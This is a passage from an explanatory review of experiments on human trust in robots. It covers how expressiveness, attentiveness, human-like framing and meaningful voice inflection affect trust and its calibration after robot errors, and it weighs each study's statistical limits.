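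When the expressive robot made errors, but not when the still robot did, activity increased in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use to think about other minds. The researchers conclude that the men treated the expressive robot's errors as social offences and the still robot's as glitches. But the same areas also help people to concentrate and deal with confusing information, so the men may simply have found it harder to ignore a robot that gestured while talking nonsense.

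The team also measured oxytocin, a hormone that researchers often link to bonding, in three samples of saliva. Drexel University reports that levels rose during the errors with both versions of the robot, even as trust fell. With the expressive robot, higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust. Topoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that the hormone made people more alert to broken social rules. Oxytocin in saliva is an indirect measure of its activity in the brain, and three samples cannot show which remark caused a rise.

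The errors always came in the third session, so a change in hormones or brain activity could partly reflect tiredness or boredom. Additional analyses, which included a varied order and better separation in time, gave only weak support for the pattern. The proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin, trust and behaviour came from exploratory analyses. With 25 men in a group, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.69. The study included no women, and oxytocin may work differently in them.

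De Visser and Krueger worked on both the 2016 and 2026 studies, and the results do not directly contradict each other. The 2016 experiments compared a computer, an avatar and a human as the advice from each slowly got worse. The 2026 study used the same robot body throughout, varied how expressive it was, and had it suddenly break the rules of conversation. A human-like manner might make people more patient with bad advice but less patient with rudeness. To test this, researchers would have to give the same expressive robot both kinds of fault.

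### An attentive robot dog that gives wrong answers

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, came closer to testing this by varying a robot's competence and social behaviour separately. Eighty students took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them break a code. The competent dog found useful cubes, while the incompetent dog found only one. The attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they did not. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

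Students then solved nine visual puzzles. The dog stood beside its chosen answer before they gave theirs, and five of its answers were wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the dog was still learning.

The incompetent dog lost much less trust if it was attentive. Students who had worked with the attentive but incompetent dog trusted its abilities about as much as those with a competent dog, and copied its wrong answers about as often. Students with the inattentive, incompetent dog trusted its abilities less and copied its wrong answers less often. In interviews, 68% of the students with the attentive but incompetent dog described a high level of trust, compared with 30% of those whose dog was neither attentive nor competent. Some said that they made mistakes too.

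The questionnaire result is fairly strong, but the evidence on behaviour is weaker. The effect of attentiveness on how often students copied the incompetent dog was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), and there were only about 20 students in each group. The puzzles also became harder, and no students tried them without the dog, so some may have reached the same wrong answers by themselves.

If the result holds up, a robot's friendly behaviour can make people's trust in it less well calibrated. The happy dance gave students no information about whether the dog could solve visual puzzles, yet it seems to have made them readier to accept wrong answers. The result may differ from the Pepper study's because people forgive a friendly robot more easily for incompetence than for rudeness. The dog searched badly but remained a pleasant companion, whereas Pepper nodded like a good listener and then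 interrupted.

### One mistake by an industrial robot

*Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) tested whether describing a robot as human-like affects trust after it makes a mistake. In the experiment, 51 people worked with a robot arm that was described either as "Paul", a colleague with human characteristics, or as "PR-5", a tool with technical specifications. The arm showed them how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It made one mistake in the second block of puzzles. For some participants, it chose the wrong place for a disk, which a person might also do. For others, it broke the rule on disk size.

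After the robot made a mistake, people's trust in it fell from 84.8 to 64.3 out of 100, and their ratings of its reliability fell from 93.5 to 66.2. It had already guided them through three puzzles without error, each taking at least 15 moves, so it had given at least 45 correct instructions. If people meant their reliability ratings as percentages, they overreacted badly, since one mistake in 46 instructions is a success rate of about 98%. They may instead have been rating how safe they felt, especially as they had to press an emergency button when the robot went wrong.

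Neither the robot's description nor the kind of mistake affected general trust. Participants rated the robot's purpose more favourably after mistakes meant to be easier to understand. They also found "Paul" more transparent than "PR-5", although both versions revealed equally little about how the arm worked, so a name may give people a false sense of understanding. But the experiment was smaller than planned, and participants did not rate "Paul" as more human-like or those mistakes as easier to understand, so it is a weak test of whether human-like descriptions make people more forgiving.

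Trust can recover even if a robot keeps making mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports experiments with robots that helped people to wash or eat. Younger adults' trust in the bathing robot fell when the errors began, but later returned to its original level although the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed low. Perhaps they learned that the bathing errors were harmless, in which case the recovery was reasonable. But they may instead have stopped paying attention to a robot that still needed watching.

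### Showing people when the advice may be wrong

A general warning does not seem to be enough. Holbrook's agent admitted it was fallible, and Manor's students knew the dog was still learning, but neither warning indicated which answers to doubt. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested a more specific signal. They argue that trust depends on how well people can predict an agent's errors, so human-like features should improve calibration only if they help people predict those errors.

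Students looked through a simulated submarine periscope and classified 96 ships by type and direction of travel. A system called SAM gave advice that was right half the time. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Participants saw SAM either as a humanoid robot or as a camera lens, and heard one of three versions of its voice:

- **Monotone:** The pitch did not rise or fall.
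- **Random inflection:** The voice rose or fell as human speech does, but this had no connection with accuracy.
- **Meaningful inflection:** The voice fell when SAM was right, as in a confident statement, and rose like a question on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

Carter and colleagues measured calibration with d′, which here measures how well people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The last two columns show what each score would mean for someone with no general tendency to accept or reject advice. The analysis included 93 people.

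| SAM's voice | d′ | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 2.06 | 85% | 15% |
| Random inflection | 2.16 | 86% | 14% |
| Meaningful inflection | 4.54 | 99% | 1% |

The two inflected voices seemed about equally human-like, so the large difference between them came from the information in the inflection. People who heard the meaningful inflection also reported more trust than those who heard the monotone, and their calibration improved during the task.

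SAM's appearance made no difference to trust or calibration, but this was not a strong test of appearance, because participants did not rate the humanoid as more human-like than the lens. In a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both pictures did notice a difference. However, users normally see only one version of a system, so a difference that appears only side by side may matter little in practice. SAM's face also could not have improved calibration, because it looked the same whether SAM's advice was right or wrong.

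The experiment does not show that a human-like voice is the best way to convey uncertainty, because it did not test alternatives such as a warning light beside the doubtful part of the answer, which might have worked as well. Carter and colleagues also trained people to recognise the meaningful inflections and made those inflections match SAM's errors perfectly. A real system would sometimes sound certain when it was wrong, and people who had learned to rely on its tone could then be easier to mislead than people who had learned to check the ship.

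Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves, for example by requiring them to deliberate before they see the advice or by showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals. Asking people to answer first may not be enough, because Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer each time and still changed most of the answers the agent disagreed with.
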